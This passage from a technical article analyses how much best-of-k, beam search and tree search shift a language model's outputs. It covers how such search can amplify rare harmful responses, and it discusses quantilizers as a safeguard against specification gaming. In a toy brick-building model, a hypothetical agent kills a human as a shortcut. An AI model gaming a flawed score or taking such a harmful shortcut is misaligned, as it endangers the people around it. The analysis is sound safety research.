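For the science and maths questions, the estimated ceilings are between a third and a half of the additive bound of 163 nats. Together with the token-by-token measurements, they suggest that with four candidates the additive bound is at least two or three times the true divergence of reasoning text. Adding log k at every step gives 355 nats, which is at least four to seven times the true divergence.

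The estimated ceilings for stories are above the additive bound, so they give no evidence that the bound is loose. A search that picks single tokens in a story may actually move the distribution by about 100 nats.

The table also shows the effect of alignment training, the fine-tuning that turns a model trained only to predict text into an assistant. Yang and colleagues find that it typically divides the branching factor by two to five, and can cut it tenfold, from 12 to 1.2, at the start of a response. The same token-by-token search will therefore usually move an aligned model less than the unaligned version, each measured from its own starting point, even though the additive bound is identical for responses of equal length.

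Sampling settings also matter. The reasoning figures in the table come from sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and the story figures come from sampling at a temperature of 1. In both cases, the sampler kept only enough of the most likely tokens to cover 90% of the probability.

Such settings are common. *Cliff Tokens* (2026), a study of where mathematical reasoning goes wrong, lists the recommended defaults for seven models, and the cut-off for Qwen3-8B is 0.8. At that setting, any token with a probability of at least 0.8 becomes the only option, so all the candidates are identical and the step adds exactly zero to the sum.

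That zero is relative to the sampler that produced the candidates. If p is the model without the cut-off, discarding tokens itself changes the distribution. An 80% cut-off adds at most log(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats, at each token before any selection. The logged probabilities must therefore come from whichever version of the model serves as p.

Longer candidates also repeat one another, though more in meaning than in exact wording. In *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) sampled continuations of partly solved grade-school maths problems and compared their meanings using embeddings (numerical representations of text). Most pairs that continued the same partial solution had a similarity above 0.95, where 1 is the maximum. More similar continuations reached fewer distinct final answers.

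Near-copies reduce the divergence only if the scorer gives them equal scores. If every continuation that makes the same argument gets the same score, and the search breaks ties at random, the search changes how often each argument appears but not how the model words it. The divergence is then the same as for a choice among a few arguments. If the scores differ even slightly between wordings, the candidates are all distinct, and the divergence can be close to S(k) even though the search has hardly changed the meaning of the output.

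### Why the measurements must come from searched text

The published entropies describe text that models generated without search. Using them for searched text can give too low an answer, because a search may choose improbable tokens even where the model is confident. With 16 candidates in the two-token example, the search returns the rare token 15% of the time. The entropy of the step is still 0.056 nats, but the divergence is 0.272 nats, almost five times as large.

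The surprisal of the chosen tokens does reflect the search's preferences, and its average here, 0.69 nats, is above the true divergence. For long, ordinary samples, Yang and colleagues substitute average surprisal for average entropy, because the two converge when the model draws each token from its own distribution. They need not converge when a search chooses the tokens. Entropy measured along searched outputs must be multiplied by k to give a valid upper limit on the divergence, while surprisal gives one without adjustment.

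Search can also lead the model into text where its later predictions are less certain. Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a response with random tokens and found that the branching factor rose sharply, then fell again as the model continued. Unexpected feedback mid-task, such as news that part of a plan had failed, also raised the branching factor.

A milder version of the effect appears when one model is run on text that another wrote. *Shorthand for Thought* (2026) took reasoning text written by QwQ-32B and measured its entropy under a related model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Entropy was higher under Qwen3-30B-A3B than under QwQ-32B for every category of token. Searched text should be closer than this to what the base model would write, since the base model proposed every piece of it. But a scorer that repeatedly prefers unlikely candidates could gradually produce text the base model would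 rarely write.

Text from outside the model can have much higher surprisal than the model's own output. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports an average of 2.56 nats per token when a language model scores existing English text, about ten times the entropy of Llama-3-70B-Instruct's answers to the science and maths questions. At that rate, the surprisal ceiling for 256 tokens would be 655 nats, and the additive bound would exceed it only with 35 or more candidates per token. A scorer that prefers conventional phrasing would instead make the text more predictable than the model's ordinary output.

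Measuring the surprisal directly takes almost no extra computation. The model computes each token's probability when it samples the token, so the search only has to record the values for the tokens it keeps. According to *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), the commercial services from OpenAI and DeepSeek return log-probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each position, which leads to slight underestimates of entropy. The surprisal ceiling and the repeated-candidate bound avoid that error because they need only the probability of the token the search chose.

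## Long blocks and rare sequences

The additive bound is close to the true divergence when the candidates are long and varied. The model then almost never samples the same block twice, so each choice adds very nearly S(k) to the divergence, as long as no two candidates tie.

### How much variety is enough

Beirami and colleagues measure variety with the Rényi entropy of order 2:

H₂ = −log Σ p(y)²

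The sum is the probability that two independent samples from p are identical, so exp(−H₂) is the chance of a match. They prove that, if the scorer never ties, S(k) exceeds the true divergence of one best-of-k choice by at most

2k(k−1) × exp(−H₂)

The proof again represents each output as a segment of the interval from 0 to 1. The gap is the information lost by recording only which segment contains the winning point, rather than the point's exact position. The winning point tends to lie towards the upper end of its segment, but this tendency is slight when the segment is short. A segment of length p(y) contributes at most 2k(k−1)p(y)² to the gap, and summing over the segments gives the bound. Since k candidates form k(k−1)/2 pairs, the gap is at most four times the expected number of matching pairs.

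With four candidates, the multiplier is 24, so if two blocks sampled from the same text match once in 10,000 attempts, the true divergence of the choice is within 0.0024 nats of S(4). For a response of sixteen such blocks, the additive bound is 10.18 nats and the true divergence is at least 10.14 nats.

The theorem's limit on the error is loose. For ten equally likely continuations, it allows a gap of 2.4 nats between S(4) and the true divergence, which is useless because S(4) is only 0.636 nats. The best-of-k formula gives a true divergence of 0.629 nats, about 1% below S(4), even though half of all draws of four contain a repeat. Occasional repeats therefore barely affect the additive bound's accuracy. The bound is very inaccurate when one continuation holds most of the probability, as in the predictable steps of the 200-token example.

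H₂ is never larger than ordinary entropy and can be much smaller. Suppose a model writes a stock phrase with probability 0.1 and otherwise produces one of billions of equally likely blocks. The ordinary entropy is high, but two samples still match 1% of the time. Ordinary entropy can therefore show that a block is too short for the theorem to help, but not that it is long enough. To bring the allowed gap below 0.01 nats with four candidates, H₂ must reach 7.8 nats. That takes at least 38 tokens at 0.207 nats per token, the figure given earlier for a DeepSeek reasoning model on science and maths questions, and at least six at 1.399 nats per token, the figure for stories from a model before alignment training.

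Anyone with the base model can estimate the chance of a match by sampling blocks from one text and averaging their probabilities, because Σ p(y)² is the average of p(y) over samples from p. Counting matches among the samples also works. *Concentration Bounds for the Collision Estimator* (2020) shows that the number of samples required for this grows with the inverse square root of the match probability. For a probability of one in a million, it is a thousand multiplied by a factor that depends on the accuracy wanted.

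### Ties

Variety in the text doesn't help if it doesn't affect the score. Some scorers only check whether a step passes a test, such as whether a line of code compiles or an equation balances. Suppose a fraction w of the base model's blocks pass, and the search picks at random among the passing candidates, or among all of them if none passes. The search then makes passing blocks more common overall but doesn't change their frequencies relative to each other.

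If each candidate passes with probability w, at least one of k candidates passes with probability 1 − (1 − w)^k. The density ratio of every passing block is that probability divided by w, which is at most 1/w. Failing blocks never become more common. The divergence of the step is therefore at most log(1/w), regardless of the number of candidates or the length of the blocks. Beirami and colleagues show that sampling until a candidate passes gives exactly log(1/w), the value that best of k approaches as k grows.

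If half of all blocks pass, the search can add at most log 2 nats however many candidates it draws, as in the counterexample with two equally likely outputs. If only 1% pass, four candidates add 0.025 nats, as in the two-token example, even if all the blocks are different. With a pass/fail scorer, four candidates add at most about 0.48 nats at any pass rate.

In a ten-step solution where 80% of the base model's continuations pass at every step, the total divergence is at most 2.2 nats, while the additive bound for sixteen candidates per step is 18.4 nats. The difference between these bounds grows with the number of steps.

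Even fairly coarse grades remove most of this reduction. With five equally common grades, the divergence for four candidates is already 0.607 nats, 95% of S(4). Breaking ties with a second score has the same effect. For example, a search that prefers the shortest passing candidate can exceed the log(1/w) limit on divergence.

### Five rare tokens in a row

When the concern is one particular output, the density ratio matters more than the KL divergence. This ratio can grow with the number of steps almost as fast as the simplest calculation suggests.

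If each token in a five-token sequence has base probability 0.01 given the tokens before it, the base model writes the sequence once in ten billion attempts. Suppose a search draws four candidates for every token, and the scorer ranks the next token of this sequence highest each time. Each step multiplies the token's probability by 3.94, as in the two-token example, so five steps multiply the sequence's probability by 3.94⁵, or about 950. The ceiling is 4⁵, or 1,024.

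Best of four over whole five-token responses also samples twenty tokens, but it can multiply the probability of any response by at most four. The stepwise search can multiply it by much more because it can assemble a response from pieces of different candidates. Beirami and colleagues describe blockwise selection as effectively scoring an exponentially large number of complete responses.

Stepwise search is only partly analogous to a larger best-of-n search. The additive bound for the five choices is 3.18 nats, about the same as for a single choice among 64 whole responses. The stepwise search therefore has about the same average divergence as best of 64, but its largest density ratio can approach that of best of 1,024.

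T choices among k candidates can multiply a sequence's probability by nearly k^T if every token in it is rare and the scorer favours each one. The increase is smaller for common tokens because no probability can exceed one. For example, a token with base probability 0.5 can at most double in probability, whatever k is.

An error in a scorer can make it favour a rare sequence at every step, even if nobody designed it to. For example, if the error rewards an odd style of writing, every token that continues the style may score well. A scorer that makes unrelated errors at different steps will rarely favour the same rare sequence throughout.

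### What a divergence says about a rare event

Suppose a base model produces some kind of harmful response with probability 10⁻⁶. If the largest density ratio is M, search multiplies the probability of each such response by at most M, so it can raise their total probability to at most M × 10⁻⁶, however many different responses there are. Best of 20 over whole responses therefore keeps the total below 2 × 10⁻⁵.

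The KL divergence supports a much weaker conclusion. By the data-processing inequality, discarding information can't increase a divergence, so one can record only whether the event happened and forget the rest of the response. If ε is the event's base probability and a its probability after search, then

a log(a/ε) + (1 − a) log[(1 − a)/(1 − ε)] ≤ KL(q‖p)

For best of 20, the divergence is at most S(20), or 2.05 nats. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the left-hand side reaches 2.05 when a is about 0.18. The divergence bound alone therefore allows the harmful event a probability of up to about 18%, roughly nine thousand times the limit from the density ratio.

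The inequality is tight here, because a distribution that makes the harmful responses 182,000 times as probable and every other response 18% less probable has a divergence of 2.05 nats. Best of 20 cannot produce such a distribution, but we cannot tell this from the divergence alone. To guarantee the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁵ using only the KL divergence, the divergence would have to be about 0.00004 nats.

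Rényi divergences lie between these two measures. They form a family indexed by an order α, with the KL divergence at α = 1 and the log of the largest density ratio as α goes to infinity. High orders give more weight to outputs with large ratios. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the value for best of n at every order:

D_α = log[n^α / (α(n−1) + 1)] / (α − 1)

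This formula is exact for continuous outputs and an upper bound for language models. Applying the data-processing inequality at order α gives a ≤ (ε × exp(D_α))^((α−1)/α). For best of 20 and the same event, order 2 limits the probability to 0.32%, and order 10 limits it to 0.005%. A small change in how the average treats large ratios therefore removes most of the weakness of the KL guarantee.

The table gives the limits for several searches, using the additive bound as the KL divergence.

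| Search | KL bound (nats) | Limit on the event from KL | Largest possible density ratio | Limit on the event from the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 4, whole responses | 0.64 | 6.3% | 4 | 0.0004% |
| Best of 20, whole responses | 2.05 | 18% | 20 | 0.002% |
| Best of 4, five tokens | 3.18 | 27% | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| Best of 4, sixteen blocks | 10.2 | 78% | 4.3 billion | none |
| Best of 4, 256 tokens | 163 | none | about 10¹⁵⁴ | none |

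Once the divergence reaches log(1/ε), which is 13.8 nats for this event, the KL limit no longer rules out a search that returns harmful responses every time. With four candidates per choice, the ratio limit stops restricting the probability of harm after ten choices, and the KL limit does so after twenty-two. Between those points, only the KL divergence gives a limit, and that limit is weak.

A sharper estimate of the KL divergence is of little use for rare events in a long stepwise search. In the 200-token example, accounting for predictable tokens reduces the figure from 127 nats to 29, but both are well above 13.8 nats, the value for an event the base model produces once in a million responses. Neither figure can therefore guarantee that such an event stays rare under the search. With a divergence of 29 nats, an event's base probability would have to be around one in 10¹²⁶⁰ before the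 KL limit fell to 1%. Knowing that the true divergence is about a quarter of the additive bound still helps when comparing searches or judging typical outputs.

### Quantilizers and the limits of their guarantee

Research on cautious AI systems reached the density-ratio guarantee in a different way. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, summarises Jessica Taylor's proposal for a *quantilizer* in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer picks an action at random from the best fraction f of a trusted distribution, such as the actions a person might take, instead of taking the action with the highest score. Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that no action becomes more than 1/f times as probable as it was in the trusted distribution.

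So if actions can do some hidden harm, measured as a number that is never negative, the expected harm rises by a factor of at most 1/f. As MIRI notes, choosing from the top 10% can multiply it by ten, and choosing from the top 1% by a hundred. The same limit applies to an event's probability, which equals the expected harm if harm is set to one when the event happens and zero otherwise. Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee for every such measure of harm achieves a higher expected score.

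Best of k over whole responses has the same ratio limit as a quantilizer with f = 1/k. The post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* says the natural way to build a quantilizer is to draw several samples from a language model and return the best, and notes that the guarantee weakens as the number of samples grows. But the two rules are not equivalent, and which one looks better depends on the measure of distance.

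Formulas from Beirami and colleagues allow a comparison between best of 20 and a quantilizer that picks from the top 5% of responses. When single responses are improbable, best of 20 beats an unsearched response 95.2% of the time, with a KL divergence of 2.05 nats. The quantilizer has the same worst-case ratio limit and wins 97.5% of the time, but its KL divergence is log 20, or 3.0 nats. If the quantilizer is limited to 2.05 nats, its win rate falls to 93.5%. Best of 20 therefore looks more efficient by KL divergence, and the quantilizer by worst-case ratio. Someone mainly concerned with rare harms has reason to prefer the comparison by worst-case ratio.

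Carey splits an action's true value into the known score and a hidden remainder, and shows that the cost guarantee for quantilizers is useful only if the remainder has an upper limit. This means there must be a limit to how much the score can underrate an action, though it may overrate one by any amount. Without that limit, the trusted distribution might be acceptable only because large hidden benefits offset large hidden harms, and selection could discard the benefits while keeping the harms.

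Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In all three, they outperformed systems trained to maximise the flawed score, but results against plain imitation of human demonstrations were mixed. Choosing from the top 1% helped substantially in a hopping task, but in a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The tested quantilizers learned from samples of the demonstrations and only approximated the ideal quantilizer, so the exact ratio limit did not carry over to them.

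Repetition causes the same problem for quantilizers as for stepwise search. Choosing from the top eighth in each of two rounds can make a particular pair of actions 64 times as probable, while choosing from the top eighth of all pairs can make it only eight times as probable. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* warns that in stock trading, separate cautious choices each day can combine into something much worse.

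*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* avoids the problem by assuming that the hidden harm is a penalty in the reward at each step, so the total harm is a sum over steps. Under this assumption, a suitable policy can be computed in polynomial time. For text, the assumption is reasonable if the harm comes from one bad token or block, but not if it comes from a combination of tokens or blocks that are harmless individually.

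A toy model in *The murderous shortcut* shows how much this difference matters. An agent must build a tower of toy bricks next to a clumsy human, who knocks over any tower containing a wobbly brick. At each step the agent places a normal brick or a wobbly one, with probability 1/4 each, and otherwise usually does nothing. With probability 10⁻²⁰ it kills the human and places a normal brick, after which wobbly bricks are safe too. The agent kills the human in more than 99% of the runs that complete a tower of 75 bricks, because killing the human doubles the number of useful actions at every later step, which eventually outweighs the tiny probability of the killing.

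Keeping only the successful runs gives a divergence of about 97 nats, the surprisal of success. An agent could instead draw 20 actions at each step and take the best, using a scorer that ranks killing above everything else. It would complete the tower in about 79% of runs, with a slightly larger divergence of about 102 nats. Yet the probability of a killing would be at most 75 × 20 × 10⁻²⁰, or 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, because the search can choose the lethal action only when it is among the 20 samples, and the base model almost never proposes it.

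Stepwise search can therefore have a useful guarantee against a rare action even when the KL divergence is around 100 nats. The guarantee comes from summing k times the action's base probability over all the steps, and it holds only if that probability stays low in every text the search reaches. In the brick game the probability is the same at every step, but a language model's chance of writing something harmful depends on what it has already written. A search that keeps choosing favoured blocks can therefore reach text where the harmful continuation is no longer rare.

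## Beam search

Two procedures share the name beam search. Both keep several partial responses (the beam), extend them, discard all but the best b, and repeat. Classical beam search enumerates the possible next tokens and ranks the results by their probability under the base model. Recent work on reasoning mostly uses a version that samples continuations at random and ranks them with a scorer. We can compute the KL divergence from the base model exactly for the classical version, but can only bound it for the sampled version.

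### Classical beam search

Classical beam search begins by keeping the b most probable first tokens. It extends each with every possible second token, keeps the b most probable pairs, and continues until the surviving sequences end. It then returns the most probable one. With b = 1, this is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step.

Nothing here is random, so a given prompt always produces the same response y, and the surprisal ceiling is exact:

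KL(q‖p) = −log p(y)

If the search returns 100 tokens with an average surprisal of 0.3 nats, the KL divergence is 30 nats. One run per prompt is enough to measure this. The density ratio of the returned response is 1/p(y), about 10¹³ in this example, and the ratio of every other response is zero. The KL divergence therefore equals the log of the largest density ratio.

The beam width b doesn't appear in the formula. Adding log b at every token would give 139 nats for a beam of four and zero for greedy decoding, even though either search might return the 30-nat response. That sum is wrong because the search examines the whole vocabulary instead of drawing b samples from it.

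Much of a deterministic search's divergence from the base model can come from lost variety, so a divergence of 30 nats doesn't mean that the text is strange. Suppose someone samples one response from the base model, stores it, and sends it to everyone who enters the same prompt. The response is an ordinary sample, but the divergence equals its surprisal, which is high because the base model would almost never write exactly the same text again.

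A wider beam can lower the divergence. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. Ten equally likely tokens can follow A, while one token follows B with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding chooses A and ends with a pair of probability 0.06, a divergence of 2.81 nats. A beam of two keeps both first tokens and finds the pair that starts with B, which has probability 0.36 and a divergence of 1.02 nats. Widening the beam doesn't always help, because the extra partial sequences it keeps can displace one that would have led to a more probable response. But a beam wide enough to keep every partial sequence returns the model's most probable response, which has the lowest divergence any deterministic search can reach.

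The most probable response may be useless. If the base model ends its reply immediately once in 10,000 attempts, the empty reply has a surprisal of 9.2 nats, compared with 30 nats for the 100-token answer. A sufficiently wide beam search would return the empty reply unless it corrected for length.

If a separate scorer ranks the enumerated sequences, the search is still deterministic and the formula still holds. A wider beam may then raise the divergence, because it adds less probable sequences for the scorer to rank.

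### Stochastic beam search

Kool and colleagues introduced stochastic beam search in 2019. It adds Gumbel noise to the log-probability of each partial sequence before ranking, and adjusts the noise so that the best extension of a sequence has the same noisy score as the sequence itself. The b surviving responses then have the same distribution as b draws from the base model without replacement.

The response with the highest noisy score is an exact sample from the base model, so a search that returns it has zero divergence from that model, even though it discards sequences at every token.

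The output diverges from the base model only if a scorer then chooses among the b finished responses. Let c be the total base probability of the b − 1 most probable responses. Drawing without replacement removes the earlier responses and rescales the probabilities of the rest by a factor of at most 1/(1 − c), so across b draws the density ratio is at most b/(1 − c). For long, varied responses c is negligible, so a beam of 16 gives a divergence of at most about log 16, or 2.8 nats, regardless of their length.

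The limit is much weaker for short answers. Drawing without replacement can force rare answers into the beam. Sampling until two tokens differed had the same effect in the earlier two-token example.

### Counting copies in scorer-guided search

At each step, scorer-guided beam search samples e continuations of each of its b partial solutions, scores all b × e candidates, and keeps the best b. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use it to test a process reward model, which scores partly finished reasoning. They set b to 4 and e to 4, 8 or 12.

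The proof of the additive bound doesn't apply to beam search because it requires all the candidates at a step to continue the same text. A beam compares continuations of different texts, and a branch that leads at one level (one round of sampling and selection) can fall behind at the next. Counting copies of a particular response avoids this difficulty.

Suppose beam search starts with N candidates and a response y takes L levels to generate. The expected number of copies of y's first block among the initial candidates is N times that block's base probability. At the next level, each surviving copy gets e new continuations, each of which matches y's second block with that block's base probability. Selection can only remove copies, so each new level multiplies the expected number of copies by at most e times the base probability of the next block. At the last level, the expected number is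 therefore at most N × e^(L−1) × p(y), where p(y) is the base probability of y.

The search can return y only if the final candidates include at least one copy. The probability of that is no greater than the expected number of copies, so

q(y)/p(y) ≤ N × e^(L−1)

where e is the expansion factor, not the base of natural logarithms. This is the counting bound. Like the additive bound, it holds whatever the scorer prefers.

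With b = 4, e = 4, N = 16 and ten levels, the ratio is at most 16 × 4⁹, or about 4.2 million, so its logarithm is at most 15.2 nats. Treating each level as a best-of-16 choice would overstate this bound as 10 × log 16, or 27.7 nats, because after the first level only four of the sixteen candidates continue any one survivor.

Beam search, like stepwise best of k, can come close to the counting bound if every block of y is rare and the scorer always favours those blocks.

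When responses differ in length, each has its own number of levels, and averaging over the searched responses gives

KL(q‖p) ≤ log N + (E_q[L] − 1) × log e

### Comparison with an unpruned tree

A tree with L levels that starts with N samples and gives each branch e continuations at every later level, without discarding any, ends with M = N × e^(L−1) leaves. Beam search discards some branches along the way, but its output would be the same if they kept growing and were ignored, so it returns one of these M leaves. If the tree's shape doesn't depend on the scores, the density ratio is at most the number of leaves, whatever rule chooses among them.

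This comparison also lowers the upper bound on the KL divergence by about one nat. Leaves that share a beginning tend to be more alike than independent samples, so M leaves are no more likely than M independent samples to include a member of any given set of responses. The majorisation argument used earlier for arbitrary selection rules then gives KL(q‖p) ≤ S(M), which is 14.2 nats in the worked example.

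The beam search in the example samples 160 blocks, 16 at each of 10 levels. An unpruned tree with 160 leaves could multiply a response's probability by at most 160, an increase of 5.1 nats in log probability. Because beam search extends only the branches that score well, it can amplify a response's probability nearly as much as a tree with 4.2 million leaves.

The table shows how the limits change when a ten-level search always has sixteen candidates per level but keeps different numbers of them.

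| Survivors b | Continuations of each, e | Log of the largest possible density ratio (nats) | Bound on KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 2 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 15.2 | 14.2 |
| 2 | 8 | 21.5 | 20.5 |
| 1 | 16 | 27.7 | 18.4 |

The first row is ordinary best of 16, because every candidate survives with a single continuation and selection happens only at the end. The last row is best of 16 at every step, and the additive bound of 10 × S(16) is the tighter limit on its KL divergence. The KL bound for two survivors is higher probably because of how it is proved. With a single survivor, the chain rule can subtract almost a nat at every level, whereas the tree argument subtracts only one nat in total.

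### Accuracy and the counting bound

*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) tests several of these settings on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The search starts with N candidates, keeps b of them, and samples N/b continuations of each, repeating this for at most 30 steps. The table shows the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model guided by the paper's own scorer, which estimates the probability that the reasoning so far is correct. The limits column assumes that a response uses all 30 steps.

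| Initial candidates N | Survivors b | Continuations of each, e | Limit on the log density ratio (nats) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1.4 | 51.2% |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 21.5 | 54.2% |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 41.6 | 56.1% |
| 100 | 50 | 2 | 24.7 | 63.8% |
| 100 | 25 | 4 | 44.8 | 63.6% |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 71.4 | 64.1% |

With four candidates, keeping fewer survivors raised both accuracy and the limit on amplification. With 100 candidates, it nearly tripled the limit but barely changed accuracy. Keeping 50 of 100 gave much better accuracy and a lower limit than keeping one of four, but took about 25 times as many samples. Someone who has the compute and wants to stay close to the base model therefore has a reason to prefer a wide beam with few continuations per survivor.

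The actual divergences are probably well below these limits, since many solutions need fewer than 30 steps. The limits are relative to the model sampled at a temperature of 0.7.

The choice of scorer, or value function, affects accuracy but not the limits. With a different scorer, accuracy over the same three four-candidate settings fell from 49.5% to 42.1%.

Gan and colleagues varied the expansion factor, e, instead. With a beam of four and their strongest scorer, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 76.0% at e = 4 to 79.8% at e = 12. For a ten-level search that starts with b × e candidates, the same increase in e raises the limit on the log density ratio from 15.2 to 26.2 nats.

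A scorer that favours common steps can also keep the divergence far below the limit, because those steps have little room to become more probable, whatever the expansion factor. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (Bu, Huang et al., 2025) shows in a simplified mathematical model that scorers based on the likelihood of success favour common lines of reasoning over rare ones.

### Searches that break the counting bound

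The counting argument holds only if every continuation is a fresh sample from the base model and no survivor receives more than e of them. Several common designs violate one of these conditions.

Some searches list the e most probable next tokens instead of sampling e tokens. A token with probability 0.01 that is on the list is always a candidate, so a scorer that prefers it makes it 100 times as probable, even if e is only four. Sampling until all candidates are different causes the same problem, but merely deleting duplicates does not. The surprisal ceiling still applies to all these searches.

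A search may also use look-ahead, generating some text beyond each candidate so that the score reflects where the candidate leads. If the search deletes this text after scoring and later samples the continuation afresh, the look-ahead affects only the score, and the counting bound still holds. If it keeps the best look-ahead as part of the response, each look-ahead counts as a separate candidate. A search that samples four continuations of a survivor and eight look-aheads for each has 32 ways to extend that survivor, so the factor per level is 32, not 4.

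Other searches give high-scoring branches more continuations. The bound then holds if e is the largest number of continuations any branch can receive, but not if e is the average. If four survivors share sixteen new continuations and each gets at least one, one survivor can get as many as thirteen. Raising e from four to thirteen increases the limit on the log ratio over ten levels from 15.2 to 25.9 nats, although the search samples no more text. Trees without pruning need the same correction if the scores decide where they branch, because the number of leaves then no longer limits the ratio.

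### What the regret analysis proves

*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analyses a search that combines random sampling with ranking by likelihood. The search samples m next tokens after each surviving prefix and estimates each token's probability from its frequency. It keeps the b prefixes with the highest estimated probability, and a reward model chooses among the b complete responses at the end. The paper's theorems concern regret, the reward of the best possible response, y*, minus the average reward of the responses the search returns.

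The theorems depend on how likely the base model is to produce y*. The largest token-level coverage coefficient, C, is the reciprocal of the lowest probability the base model assigns to any token in y*, given the tokens before it. The coefficient for the whole response is C̄ = 1/p(y*). Its logarithm is the surprisal of y*, which is also the exact KL divergence from the base model of a search that always finds y*.

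He and colleagues first construct a case in which ordinary beam search fails. The correct first token has probability 1/C, and the remaining probability is spread thinly over a huge vocabulary. If the search draws m samples per prefix, any wrong token that appears once gets an estimated probability of 1/m, far above its true value. The continuations of wrong tokens are very predictable, so these branches soon outrank the correct one. With C = 50 and a beam of 2 to m/2 prefixes, the search drops y* at least half the time when m is 156 or less. In general, the number of samples needed per prefix grows with C².

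The remedy is to filter out tokens whose frequency falls below a threshold. With this filter, the number of samples needed per prefix grows almost in proportion to C and with the square of the response length. For best of n over whole responses, the number of samples needed for comparable guarantees grows with C̄. For a response of 20 tokens with probability 0.5 each, C is 2 and C̄ is about a million.

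The threshold in the theorem is just below the true probability of the correct token, which is unknown in a real search. A practical version sets the threshold to 0.3 times the highest frequency among the sampled tokens. In simulations with a synthetic language model, filtered beam search had its largest advantage when a single attempt succeeded 1% of the time, and a much smaller advantage at 30%.

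The full bound also includes the reward model's errors:

regret ≤ Pr(the search loses y*) + ε_opt + 2 × √C̄ × ε_RM

Here ε_opt is the reward model's error on y*, and ε_RM is its root-mean-square error over the base model's responses. More samples reduce the first term but not the last. For a 100-token response with a surprisal of 30 nats, √C̄ is about 3.3 million. Regret can't exceed one, so the bound is informative only if ε_RM is below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. He and colleagues also construct cases with regret of this order, so the dependence on C̄ isn't an artefact of the proof. They avoid the term in a version that makes the final choice by estimated likelihood instead of a reward model.

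The most restrictive assumption is prefix competitiveness, which requires every prefix of y* to be more probable than any other prefix of the same length, by a factor that grows exponentially with length. The correct token is then always the most probable next token, so greedy decoding with exact probabilities would return y*. The theorem therefore describes how much work it takes to find the base model's most probable response when the probabilities have to be estimated from samples. It doesn't cover problems where the search must return a response that is less probable under the base model.

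Some such condition is unavoidable when the search uses likelihood to choose which prefixes to keep. If the correct answer has probability 1/8 and a wrong one 7/8, a beam of one discards the correct answer at least three quarters of the time, however many samples it draws. A wider beam can still return the correct answer when a few wrong prefixes are more probable than the correct one, provided the reward model makes the final choice.

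None of the theorems bounds the KL divergence, but a lemma in the proof limits the density ratio. If βₜ is the threshold at token t, then

Pr(the search returns y and y* survives) ≤ p(y) × (1/β₁) × (1/β₂) × … × (1/β_L)

A token's expected frequency equals its base probability, so the chance that its frequency reaches βₜ is at most that probability divided by βₜ. The proof uses the survival of y* only to ensure that the filter leaves a response to return, so the same limit applies to any run that ends with at least one response in the beam. If every run does, a threshold of 0.25 at each of ten tokens keeps the divergence below 13.9 nats, regardless of the number of samples.

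Without a filter, a token needs to appear only once in m samples, so the threshold is effectively 1/m. The lemma then gives a ratio of at most m^L, the same as the counting bound with N = e = m. With the thresholds from the theorem, the limit is at most 1.4 nats above the surprisal of y*. For the 100-token response, this puts the limit at no more than 31.4 nats, compared with exactly 30 for a search that always returns that response.

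## Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) keeps the whole tree and can return to any branch later, whereas beam search permanently drops branches that fall behind. The method became well known through game-playing programs such as AlphaZero, and language-model versions treat the next token or sentence as the next move. The search uses its compute budget to run simulations, each of which follows the tree down to one unexplored point and evaluates it.

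Log k bounds how far best of k moves the output from the base model, but the log of the number of simulations is not a valid bound for tree search in general. Many tree searches list the possible tokens instead of sampling them, so a token's base probability affects how soon the search tries it but doesn't limit how often the search returns it.

### One search at one position

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, describe PPO-MCTS, a token-by-token version of the search. It searches over the outputs of a model already trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method. PPO also trains a value network, which predicts the reward a partial text will eventually earn. Developers usually discard this network after training, but PPO-MCTS uses it to score partial texts.

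To choose one token, the search starts at the root, which is the text so far, and runs a fixed number of simulations. Each begins with selection. At every node, the search moves to the token a with the highest value of

V(a) + c × p(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Here V(a) is the current value estimate for the token, p(a) its base probability, n(a) the number of earlier visits to it, N the number of visits to the node, and c a constant. This is the PUCT rule. The second term is a bonus that favours tokens with high base probability and shrinks as their visit counts grow.

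When selection reaches an unexplored node, the search expands it by adding the k most probable next tokens as children. The value network then evaluates the new text, so the search does not need to generate a full response. The search backs up the result by updating the average values and visit counts on the path to the root.

After the last simulation, the search either takes the root's most visited child as the next token or samples a child a with probability proportional to n(a)^(1/τ), where n(a) is the child's visit count and τ is a temperature. It then appends the token to the text and repeats the procedure. In one example, the task is to continue "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one ..." in a positive tone. The PPO model's most likely next token is "bad", but after the search it is "person".

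### What the visit counts approximate

Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, show that PUCT's visit counts approximate the solution of an optimisation problem. Let π(a) be the share of visits that token a receives. The visits approach the distribution π that maximises

Σ π(a)V(a) − λ × KL(p‖π)

The first term is the average value and the second is a penalty for moving away from the base model. The weight λ is c√N / (N + K), where N is the number of simulations and K is the number of available tokens. For large N, λ is about c/√N, so running 100 times as many simulations reduces it to about a tenth, as does dividing c by 10.

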